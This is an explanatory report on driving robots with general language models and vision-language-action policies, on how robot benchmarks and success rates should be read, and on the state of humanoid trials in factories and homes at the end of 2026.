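The model also decides at the start how closely to supervise the arm. An easy job might take 2 to 4 calls. For a harder one, it can stop the gripper four centimetres above the table to check the alignment, which takes 4 to 7 calls, or make small corrections throughout, which takes 8 to 20.

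Google's video shows that the method can work, but not how often it does. Engineers had to calibrate the camera and write every command in the list. Argon chose where and how to grasp, but did not have to calculate how to move the gripper there using about seven motors.

Rao's other example involves Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, made by Boston Dynamics. Argon had to make Spot pick up drinks cans, step on a bin's pedal and drop the cans in. Argon first built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and practised balancing on three legs there. Two more AI agents then checked whether the foot was over the real pedal and the hand was over the opening. No engineer had to build the simulated scene, but the prompt told Argon to use a prepared set of skills for Spot.

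### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general language models on a whole humanoid robot, a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). Each model controlled the robot through a coding agent, software that let it write and run programs.

For each task, the model had five practice episodes in a row. It could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, starting each one with a fresh copy of those files. The rooms, lighting and layout changed, and so did details such as the melody or the height of the shelf. The ten tasks were:

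- playing a given melody on a toy piano, making a chess move that gives checkmate, and adding a number on an abacus
- carrying a box to a shelf, putting a dish in a dishwasher rack, and moving laundry from a chair into a washing machine
- fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, pouring water through a coffee dripper, and watering every plant in the room
- walking to a goal without moving a package.

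To succeed at the coffee task, the robot had to get at least 150 millilitres through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. A failed episode could still earn some of the 100 points available.

| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the machine, so Astra's other 21 successes came from 50 attempts at the remaining five tasks. All the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes. The tested models could work out a sum and press the right key, but they had great trouble handling loose cloth and fitting a plate between the pins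 of a rack.

Results can be very different on other tasks. Three days later, Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 had both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam. The exam's ten workplace scenarios include making milk tea and working as a cashier.

### Eight real robots

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the widest test on real hardware, which used the original GPT-6 Astra on eight set-ups, from single arms to a wheeled robot and a Unitree G1. The model had no demonstrations and no ready-made commands to pick, place or insert an object. People gave it written information such as joint limits and camera positions. For some robots, they also gave advice on where to grasp. The model normally had 60 minutes per attempt. A person judged the result, and an operator held an emergency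 stop.

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth with one arm | 2 of 4 |
| Inserting a plug, on three set-ups | 0 of 11 |
| Navigating and searching with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Picking up and dropping objects with the humanoid | 2 of 3 |

Most of these samples are tiny, and even 0 successes in 11 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about a quarter. Still, the pattern matches the result with the puzzle piece in Huxiu's test. Astra could use nearly any robot to carry a rigid object to the right place, but it failed when two parts had to fit closely together.

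Astra also moved a camera to get a better view. An attempt to put a flower in a vase with a single arm failed because the stem hid the opening from the wrist camera. On a two-armed robot, Astra moved the free arm until its camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. Demonstrations seldom show this behavior because teleoperators usually watch the scene with their own eyes.

The results depended on the commands that people supplied for controlling the robot. With a pair of five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object when it set the fingers itself, but succeeded in all three when it used grasping routines that people had written. In the same team's simulated tests on RoboDojo, Astra succeeded 9.7% of the time when it set joint angles, 15.6% when it set gripper positions and 18.1% when it gave a direction and a distance. Berman and colleagues also found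 that a model's score depends as much on the robot and the form of control as on the model. None of the models they tested got a simulated G1 up from the floor.

### Supervising a VLA

A general model can also leave the detailed movements to a VLA and step in when they look wrong. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulation test of this approach by the robotics company Galbot, with π0.5 as the VLA. On RoboDojo, π0.5 proposes a chunk of 50 actions. GPT-6 Astra either lets the robot carry out the first 1 to 15 or replaces them with a correction of 1 to 5 steps, then observes the scene again.

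| Test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| Five-fingered hands, ten tasks, with partial credit | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Each figure comes from 50 attempts, except the RoboDojo result for π0.5 alone, which is adjusted from published scores. On RoboDojo, Astra and π0.5 together scored 100 out of 100 at folding clothes, compared with 40 for Astra alone. Astra did better alone at sorting objects into categories. This sorting needs only simple movements, so a VLA's suggestions add little and can be wrong. RoboLab consists mostly of this kind of task, and π0.5 had trained on RoboDojo's tasks but not on RoboLab's scenes.

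Astra changed few of the movements. π0.5 produced about 86% of the steps on RoboDojo and 88% of those with the five-fingered hands. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* shows that Astra's checking matters more than its delegation. When Astra only gave π0.5 a subgoal, the pair succeeded 5.8% of the time on RoboDojo, no better than π0.5's 6.9% alone. When Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time, they succeeded 25.8% of the time. With notes and code that Astra had prepared from the benchmark's demonstrations, the rate rose to 54.2%, though Astra used about seven times as many tokens.

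A VLA can perform worse when a weaker language model supervises it. In tests by Berman and colleagues, VLAs supervised by a language model did worse overall than the same VLAs alone, because the language models rejected good movements. With the best language models, the drop was small, and they helped on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

### Hours for seconds of movement

General models respond far too slowly to keep a legged robot upright. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling one directly requires about 83 decisions a second, but their models took 2.5 to 5 seconds to make each decision, even without a reasoning step. Huxiu reports that Astra kept a four-legged robot walking for only five seconds when it had to supply the movements at 50 Hz. In Galbot's test of direct motion planning, 30 seconds of walking took 250 calls to Astra, which averaged 40 seconds each and about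 2.8 hours in total. A separate controller for balance removes this problem, as it does for a VLA.

A robot arm can wait between movements, so slow decisions mainly make a task take longer. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task, and Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computing. π0 computes a second of movement in 73 milliseconds. Simulated tests usually don't show the effect of this delay because the simulator pauses while the model computes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports a test in a simulated kitchen where the clock kept running. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the egg had charred by the time it did so.

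This route is also expensive per task because it uses so many tokens. Playground estimates that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a real-robot version of RoboDojo, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Easy tasks cost much less. On one simulated benchmark that Astra nearly always solved, each attempt used about a million tokens, which cost roughly a dollar, but still took nearly an hour. At the same price per token, Galbot's RoboDojo tests would have cost about $87 per success with Astra alone and $26 with help from the VLA π0.5, which also raised the success rate.

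These costs could fall quickly. Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the best language model would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months of progress is a short basis for such a forecast, and the saving comes entirely from the model failing less often. Cheaper models would also lower costs. In November, Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen, described as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday agent work (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*).

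A VLA, by contrast, needs most of its resources before the robot starts work, such as the thousands of hours of recordings used to train π0. A general model can attempt a new task immediately, which makes it attractive for jobs a robot does only a few times. Demonstrations still help a general model when they are available. In a simulated humanoid benchmark, Astra's success rate rose from 70.8% to 90.8% when it could first study recordings of the tasks and write its own notes and code. The gain was smaller when the new task differed from the recordings.

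### Weights or skills

Jena and colleagues describe robot learning as a choice between weights and skills. A VLA stores what it has learned in its weights, and changing its behaviour normally requires more training. An agent that writes code stores what it has learned in programs, and it can correct a program as soon as it fails.

This makes written skills easier to inspect. If Argon's gripper misses the napkin, an engineer can check in the command log whether the coordinates were wrong or the arm failed to reach them, as engineers could with older pipelines of separate modules. But a readable log can still contain a false conclusion. In one RoboDojo test, Astra treated a mug as hanging on a peg because its handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, but the mug ended up on the table.

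A system can also accumulate skills written as code by revising its programs and keeping them for later tasks. Jena and colleagues found that only a few very recent systems, among them ASPIRE, ENPIRE and RoboClaw, revise programs, keep them and compare several candidates. Shops already sell robot skills, but these are fixed recordings that do not adapt, for example by gripping a soft fruit more gently.

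A simulated test called RoboColiseum shows how much the revising matters. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that when the testers stopped telling the model how far a movement had deviated from its command, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, Astra picked up a block and then repeated the same failed attempt to place it.

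The strongest argument for learned weights is that people, and apparently language models, find it hard to describe skilled contact with objects in words or code. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the test's creator says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots learned both tasks from hundreds of demonstrations, using only vision. On RoboColiseum, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon all beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four lost to a specialised policy called Paimon at more complex handling, such as opening doors and pouring. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

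A written program can call a learned policy as one of its commands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, suggests that general models may eventually use any connected robot as a tool, much as they use software. It cautions that direct control may be less reliable than established systems where safety matters. A language model can also train a policy itself. When Berman and colleagues gave models four hours and a graphics processor, GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most capable balance and walking controllers by reinforcement learning.

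General models may already combine the two routes. Playground suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do better on robot tasks than their coding scores would predict because their developers trained them specifically for robots, though its data cannot confirm this. If that explanation is right, part of the recent success of written skills also comes from learned weights.

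## What benchmark scores measure, 2023 to 2026

π0.5 completes 96.9% of its attempts on LIBERO and 6.9% on RoboDojo, although it trained on demonstrations for both. A success rate therefore means little without a description of the test behind it. LIBERO, which dates from 2023, is the test that papers on VLAs report most often.

### A LIBERO task

LIBERO's four sets of ten tasks, all for a simulated Franka arm, focus on spatial layout, objects, goals and longer jobs. In one task, the instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. The simulator knows where every object is, so software can check at each step whether the dressing is in the basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, define the score as a probability:

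$$J = P\big(G(s_t, \ell) = 1 \ \text{for some}\ t \le H\big)$$

Here s_t is the state of the scene at step t, ℓ is the instruction, H is the time limit, and G is 1 if the state meets the goal and 0 if it doesn't, with no partial credit. Researchers usually estimate J from 50 attempts per task, or 2,000 across all four sets.

LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as the training demonstrations, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice. Kadam and Parsa list scores of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for Qwen-VLA, about 98% for X-VLA and 98.6% for SimVLA. Three models with scores in this range, VLA-0, VLA-Adapter and SimVLA, had no robot pretraining. LIBERO scores can therefore no longer show what pretraining on thousands of hours of robot recordings adds.

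Small differences in benchmark scores can't rank the leading models. With 2,000 attempts, chance alone can move a score of 97% by about 0.75 points in either direction. Reporting only the best of several saved versions of a model can also raise its score. *MemoryVLA* (2025) describes testing a model after every 1,000 training steps and reporting the best result. If ten saved versions all have a true success rate of 97%, and each makes 500 attempts at one set of tasks with results that vary independently, the best will typically score about 98.2% by luck.

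### The same tasks with small changes

Zhou and colleagues changed the LIBERO tasks and retested models trained on the originals. When they moved the objects, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell from above 90% to zero, while π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the LIBERO-Goal tasks.

It is less clear how small the changes were. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed completely by about 0.4 units. If these units are metres, as is usual in this kind of simulator, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, a large shift on a table.

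Other changes give clearer evidence. When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with "xxx".

LIBERO's demonstrations help explain this. If the bottle of dressing is always in nearly the same place, a policy can succeed by repeating one path, and training does little to teach it to locate the bottle. The failures therefore show what models learn from narrow data, not the most they could learn. π0.5 did much better in unfamiliar homes after training on recordings from about 100 other homes.

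*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: camera view, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. According to *DIVA* (2026), the benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, a model attempts each one once, and the official rules allow training only on the original demonstrations. The table also includes two newer models, MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) and the world-action model from *ΔWAM* (2026). The first results column is the average across all seven kinds of change, weighted by the number of tasks.

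| Model | All changes | Camera view | Starting pose | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| π0 | 54% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 71% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| MCF-Proto | 81% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| ΔWAM | 88% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |

Fei and colleagues report that changing the camera or the robot's starting pose cuts success from 95% to below 30%. That drop describes π0, which scored 94.2% on the original tasks, but OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell less. Its wrist camera helped because the test moved only the external camera. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the view changed.

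Rewording the instructions lowered performance relatively little, mainly because many models made little use of them. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the object tasks and clearly worse only on the long tasks. When the researchers changed the target within the same scene, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

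### Newer models on the altered tests

Models from 2026 do better on LIBERO-Plus, but their results are uneven. ΔWAM works from nearly any starting pose but fails in about four of ten attempts when the camera or the objects move. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 88.1% with noisy images and 9.8% with a changed camera. Progress on this benchmark has also been modest, with ΔWAM scoring 2.1 points higher overall than π0.5, a model from April 2025.

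Training on more varied images helps a great deal. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a model with ordinary training succeeded in 16.8% of tests with changed cameras. Training on recordings with altered cameras raised this to 74.7%, but the score on the original tasks fell from 91.1% to 78.7%. Rendering the same moments from several viewpoints and training the model to choose consistent actions across them brought the scores to 87.2% with changed cameras and 94.2% on the original tasks. The problem is fixable, but after such training the changed-camera score no longer shows how the model handles a kind of change it hasn't trained for.

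A high score on an unaltered test can be misleading. RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, has a clean version and one that varies clutter, lighting, background, table height and the wording of instructions. In August 2026, according to *XPolicyLab*, Fast-WAM had the highest score on the clean version, 77.8%, but scored only 1.9% on the varied one. π0.5 was third on the clean version with 70.7% and scored 46.0% on the varied one.

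### Simulations matched to real robots

Tests such as LIBERO-Plus measure whether a skill still works after changes inside a simulator, but not whether it works on a real arm. SimplerEnv, from 2024, simulates two real set-ups, Google's robot and the WidowX arm. Its developers tuned the simulated arms to respond to commands like the real ones and made the scenes look like the real scenes. Kadam and Parsa report that policies' results in these simulations correlate strongly with those on the real robots.

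That agreement applies only to the conditions the developers matched. *The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of 582 papers, notes that SimplerEnv doesn't support wrist cameras and has failed to predict how well recent general-purpose VLAs perform.

NVIDIA similarly claims that the ranking on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, agrees closely with RoboArena's real-robot ranking. In early December 2026, a language-model agent called AMP1 led RoboLab with a success rate of 86.0%, while π0.5 had 28.0%. These success rates may not carry over to real robots, even if the ranking does.

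### Real trials without a person in the room

Real trials avoid this problem but take a lot of work, because someone has to judge each attempt and put the objects back. AutoEval automates both jobs. After a policy tries to put an object in a drawer, for example, the system checks whether it succeeded and has the robot restore the scene. Kadam and Parsa report that AutoEval can run day and night, that its scores closely match those from trials run by people, and that other researchers can use its WidowX scenes. It would be hard to use for tasks that a robot can't undo, such as cracking eggs.

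### Blind comparisons at seven institutions

A single test site, automated or not, still has the same few tables and objects. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, take the opposite approach and let testers choose their own tasks and scenes. Seven universities took part, all using the same type of Franka arm. A comparison works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random. The tester doesn't know which they are.
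2. The tester arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The first policy attempts the task. The tester restores the scene, and the second policy attempts it.
4. The tester gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

Developers run their models on their own servers, so they can enter a closed model without sharing its weights. The first study compared seven policies, two at a time, in 612 blind sessions. To build a reference ranking, testers also ran the other five policies on each session's task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. But the blind comparisons had an advantage, because the reference used the same tasks and scenes.

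### From wins to a ranking

To turn wins into a ranking, a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model gives each policy a strength s. The probability that policy A beats policy B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose testers compare three policies, with 30 comparisons for each pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times, and A beats C 24 times. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, because they predict that A beats B in 4/(4+2) of comparisons, B beats C in 2/(2+1), and A beats C in 4/(4+1). Real results rarely fit exactly, so software searches for the strengths that make the observed wins most likely.

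Leaderboards often convert strengths to Elo points, the scale used in chess. Doubling a policy's strength adds about 120 points, so if B has 1,500 points, A has about 1,620 and C about 1,380. The method can also rank policies that testers have never compared directly. If they had compared A and C only with B, the strengths of A, B and C would still be 4, 2 and 1.

The basic model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions. In RoboArena, however, very easy and very hard tasks do little to show which policy is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of task difficulty and of how well each policy suits different groups of tasks, which made the ranking more accurate. An Elo score is still relative, so the best policy on a leaderboard may fail most of its attempts.

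### Real-robot standings

The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build* gives RoboArena's top three for early June 2026. Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge* lists success rates from February for RoboChallenge, a separate test with 30 tasks on real robot arms.

| Leaderboard | Model | Result | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
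| RoboArena | Spirit v1.6 | 1,924 points | Unconfirmed for this version |
| RoboArena | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 1,881 points | Open |
| RoboArena | DreamZero | 1,763 points | Open |
| RoboChallenge | DM0 | 37.3% | Unconfirmed |
| RoboChallenge | π0.5 | 17.7% | Open |
| RoboChallenge | π0 | 9% | Open |

On the usual Elo scale, Spirit's 43-point lead over NVIDIA's Cosmos model means it would win about 56% of their comparisons. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that Spirit's score had low confidence. It also reports that a VLA from Spirit AI, the Chinese company behind the model, is open source, but does not name the version.

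In the same month, Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, reported signs that someone had manipulated the benchmark. Some teams that had volunteered as testers often left assigned comparisons unfinished. This can distort a ranking if testers recognise their own model and abandon the comparisons it loses. RoboArena changed its procedures and now marks models with few comparisons, though having few comparisons is not in itself a sign of cheating.

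These standings are probably out of date. In November, Playground reported that nine of the ten best policies in its combined rating had appeared within three months. General language models ranked first and second. Playground attributes much of the recent progress to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both closed models. But the rating is not a real-robot leaderboard, and Playground sells evaluations.

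### How to judge a success rate

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. Researchers calculate it with a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 experiments. For small samples, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

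Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The simpler formula in many textbooks would give 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. More attempts narrow the range:

| Successes | Attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 60–98% |
| 18 | 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 | 50 | 79–96% |
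| 90 | 100 | 83–94% |
| 927 | 1,030 | 88–92% |

A robot that succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of 84%. Comparing two robots takes even more attempts. If one succeeds 18 times out of 20 and another 14 times, the 20-point gap could be due to chance. Researchers need about 200 attempts with each robot to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 90% and 80%.

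*The Evaluation Bottleneck of Vision-Language-Action Models* found that many studies with real robots use only 10 to 20 attempts per task, and that only 16.7% of the surveyed papers give confidence intervals or something similar.

An interval also applies only to the conditions tested. A thousand attempts with one cup in one kitchen give a precise estimate of how the robot performs with that cup in that kitchen, but they don't measure how it would perform in another kitchen. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that researchers routinely treat a score from one fixed set-up as evidence of general skill.

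To make a success rate meaningful, a report has to state:

- **Trials:** how many attempts the robot made at each task, and whether the researchers excluded any. They should also state how they chose the version of the model that they tested.
- **Criterion:** what counted as success, who judged it, and whether the score includes partial credit.
- **Resets:** who put the objects back, and how precisely. Returning a cup to a marked spot makes the next attempt easier than leaving it anywhere on the table.
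- **Interventions:** how often a person helped, and whether those attempts still counted as successes.
- **Speed:** how long an attempt took and what the time limit was. In the 582 papers, 57.9% gave success rate as their only main measure.
- **Novelty:** whether the objects, rooms and instructions were absent from training. Artificial Analysis's humanoid test, for example, scores models in scenes that differ from those they practised in.

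Recordings let outsiders check some of these points. *RoboChallenge* (2025) describes publishing the robot's movements and videos from its tests. O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, reports that the RoboColosseum project plans to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 real robots and to publish every attempt, including failures.

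## Factories, homes and the limits of hardware at the end of 2026

A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 laboratory attempts may be of little use in a factory, where it has to keep pace with a production line for a whole shift and someone has to deal with every part it drops. Google DeepMind reported results from both settings when it announced a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. The laboratory tests covered more than 200 tasks, and a humanoid running the model sorted parts at two Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate.

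### Laboratory results for Gemini Robotics 2.5

The laboratory tasks included serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), success rates rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These gains are relative, so if the earlier model succeeded in 40% of attempts at a task, a 30% gain would bring the rate to 52% and a 100% gain would bring it to 80%.

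Figures for single tasks appear in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026):

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off its hook and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
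| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The mug result is a relative gain of 159%, so the range of 30 to 100% must describe averages over groups of tasks. These seven are probably among the largest improvements. The zeros also need caution. In Google's July results, Gemini Robotics 2 used a dustpan successfully in 32% of attempts, so the November test was either harder or used a different model for comparison. If the earlier model had never trained on closing toolboxes, the jump to 93% may come more from new demonstrations than from a better model.

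The result for trousers is hard to square with Google's claim of human-level dexterity, since most adults can fold a pair nearly every time.

### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Cars on a production line need different parts, so factories place the parts in containers in the order of the cars, a job called kitting. At Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 moved metal brackets from a bin of loose parts into such containers. A reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the job's progress while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as being in its proof-of-concept phase.

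According to 智东西, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the model improved markedly after a few weeks of training on the task and lost little performance when the robot moved to the real line. The small loss is encouraging because policies often do much worse in a new place, but the general model needed weeks of extra training for one kind of job.

Google has not published the number of trials, the time per task or the pace of the line, according to 凤凰网. The published accounts describe the work as autonomous but don't give the number of human interventions. If the 96% success rate comes from 24 successes in 25 attempts, the true rate could be between about 80% and 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would narrow to 95–97%.

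It is also unclear what counted as one attempt. A success could mean placing one bracket correctly or completing a whole container without a mistake, and the same success rate would imply very different numbers of mistakes over a shift.

### What 96% means over a shift

Suppose that 96% is the chance p that a single pick succeeds, and that the picks are independent. For n picks,

$$P(\text{no failures}) = p^n, \qquad \text{expected failures} = n(1-p)$$

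The robot then has about a 66% chance (0.96^10) of handling a tray of ten brackets without a failure. A robot that picks one bracket every 30 seconds makes 960 picks in an eight-hour shift, and about 38 of them fail. The table compares this with higher success rates.

| Success per pick | Faultless trays of ten | Failures in 960 picks | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 38 | 12.5 minutes |
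| 99% | 90% | 10 | 50 minutes |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 83 hours |

Even at a 99.9% success rate per pick, only 38% of shifts would pass without a failure. If Google counted whole trays of ten, a 96% chance of a faultless tray implies a success rate of 99.6% per pick, or about four failures a shift instead of 38.

Real failures are rarely independent. A bent bracket or a patch of glare can cause several in a row, and this makes the average time between failures misleading. A robot can also try again after a failed pick. If it notices a share d of its failures and gets one more try at each, its success rate becomes

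$$p' = p + (1-p)\,d\,p$$

With p at 96%, a robot that notices nine in ten failures and tries again reaches 99.5%, or about five failures a shift. One that notices only half has about 20. If the 96% already includes second tries, this improvement isn't available. Current planners are weak at noticing failures. In the tests by Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 often misjudged how far a task had progressed, though seeing that a gripper is empty is probably easier. Some mistakes also leave no chance to retry. For example, if the robot puts the wrong bracket in a slot and doesn't notice, a worker finds out when the car arrives.

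How much a failure matters depends on who has to fix it. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, a robot that fails 38 times in a shift takes up 77 minutes of the worker's time, so one person could look after six robots at most. At a 99.9% success rate, the same person could in principle look after about 250.

Learned policies can reach such rates on narrow tasks. Policies trained with RL-100, which starts from human demonstrations and continues with trial and error on real robots, completed all 1,000 test episodes across eight tasks. Their true average success rate in those conditions is therefore very likely above 99.6%. Showing that a robot reaches 99.9% takes about 3,000 consecutive successes, or 25 hours of work at one pick every 30 seconds. A factory trial could collect that many attempts in a week, which makes the missing count for the Mercedes trial more regrettable.

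### Orders, trials and robots at work

Robot companies report their progress in orders, shipments and pilots, which measure different things. An order is a promise to buy, often with conditions. A shipment delivers a robot to a customer, but the customer may be a university rather than a factory. In a pilot, a robot works at a real site while engineers supervise it. Few companies publish hours worked, parts handled and human interventions, the figures needed to show that their robots do paid work without help.

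Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes an agreement between Apptronik and the logistics company GXO for up to 1,000 Apollo robots over four years. GXO would pay for the robots as a service, and the plan depends on successful trials. An unsigned online database, Humanoid Intel's *Apollo*, lists a further contract for 500 robots with a car-industry supplier. The database doesn't name the supplier, so outsiders can't confirm the contract, and it still gives Apollo's status as "pilot".

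The work at Mercedes-Benz has been at the trial stage for a long time. Apollo robots had spent about a year on trial at Kecskemét and Berlin when Mercedes decided to invest in Apptronik, according to heise online's *Humanoid robots*. Only a handful were in use, and they learned their tasks from people who steered them remotely, according to CarSifu's *Mercedes-Benz takes stake in robotics maker Apptronik, tests robots in factories*. They carried components to the line and did quality checks. In January 2026, NASA's *Humanoid Robots Assist Assembly Lines* stated that the robots were "currently helping humans in factories build Mercedes-Benz cars". Ten months later, the bracket sorting was still a proof of concept.

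BMW is also testing humanoids, and eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that the company is expanding its tests at Spartanburg in the United States and Leipzig in Germany. BMW Group presents such projects as a way to develop the technology under real industrial conditions. Its earlier trial at Spartanburg has one of the fuller public records. In November 2025, Figure reported that its Figure 02 robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts there in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 parts an hour. Figure gave its requirements as a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of more than 99% of parts and no interventions during a shift, but it did not publish a log showing how often the robots met them.

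Agility Robotics reported in the same month that its two-legged robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic bins at a GXO warehouse in Georgia. This was paid work, but moving identical bins between fixed places needs little of the general skill that VLAs are meant to provide, so the result is better evidence for walking robots than for language-guided ones.

Chinese companies ship far more humanoids. Unitree reported shipping more than 5,500 in 2025, and AgiBot built its 5,000th robot that December. Many of these machines go to laboratories, schools and shows, or to sites that record training data, so the totals are a poor measure of factory work. UBTech, which does sell to factories, had more than 800 million yuan in orders in November 2025 but was only beginning large deliveries. Tesla was already installing production lines for its Optimus humanoid, according to Sacra's *Apptronik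 Balances Cost and Supply Resilience*, but Elon Musk, the chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

Robot arms on fixed or wheeled bases attract less attention than legged robots, but some have come closer to ordinary work. The π\*0.6 robots that assembled boxes for real packaging had two arms and no legs. Legs add cost and a risk of falling without helping with many jobs at a table or conveyor.

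### Robots in homes

A home robot can be slow, since nobody minds if it takes an hour to load the dishwasher at night, but it has no engineer nearby to correct its mistakes. If tidying up takes 100 picks a day, a 96% success rate leaves the owner an average of four mistakes to find each evening, while a 99.9% rate leaves one every ten days.

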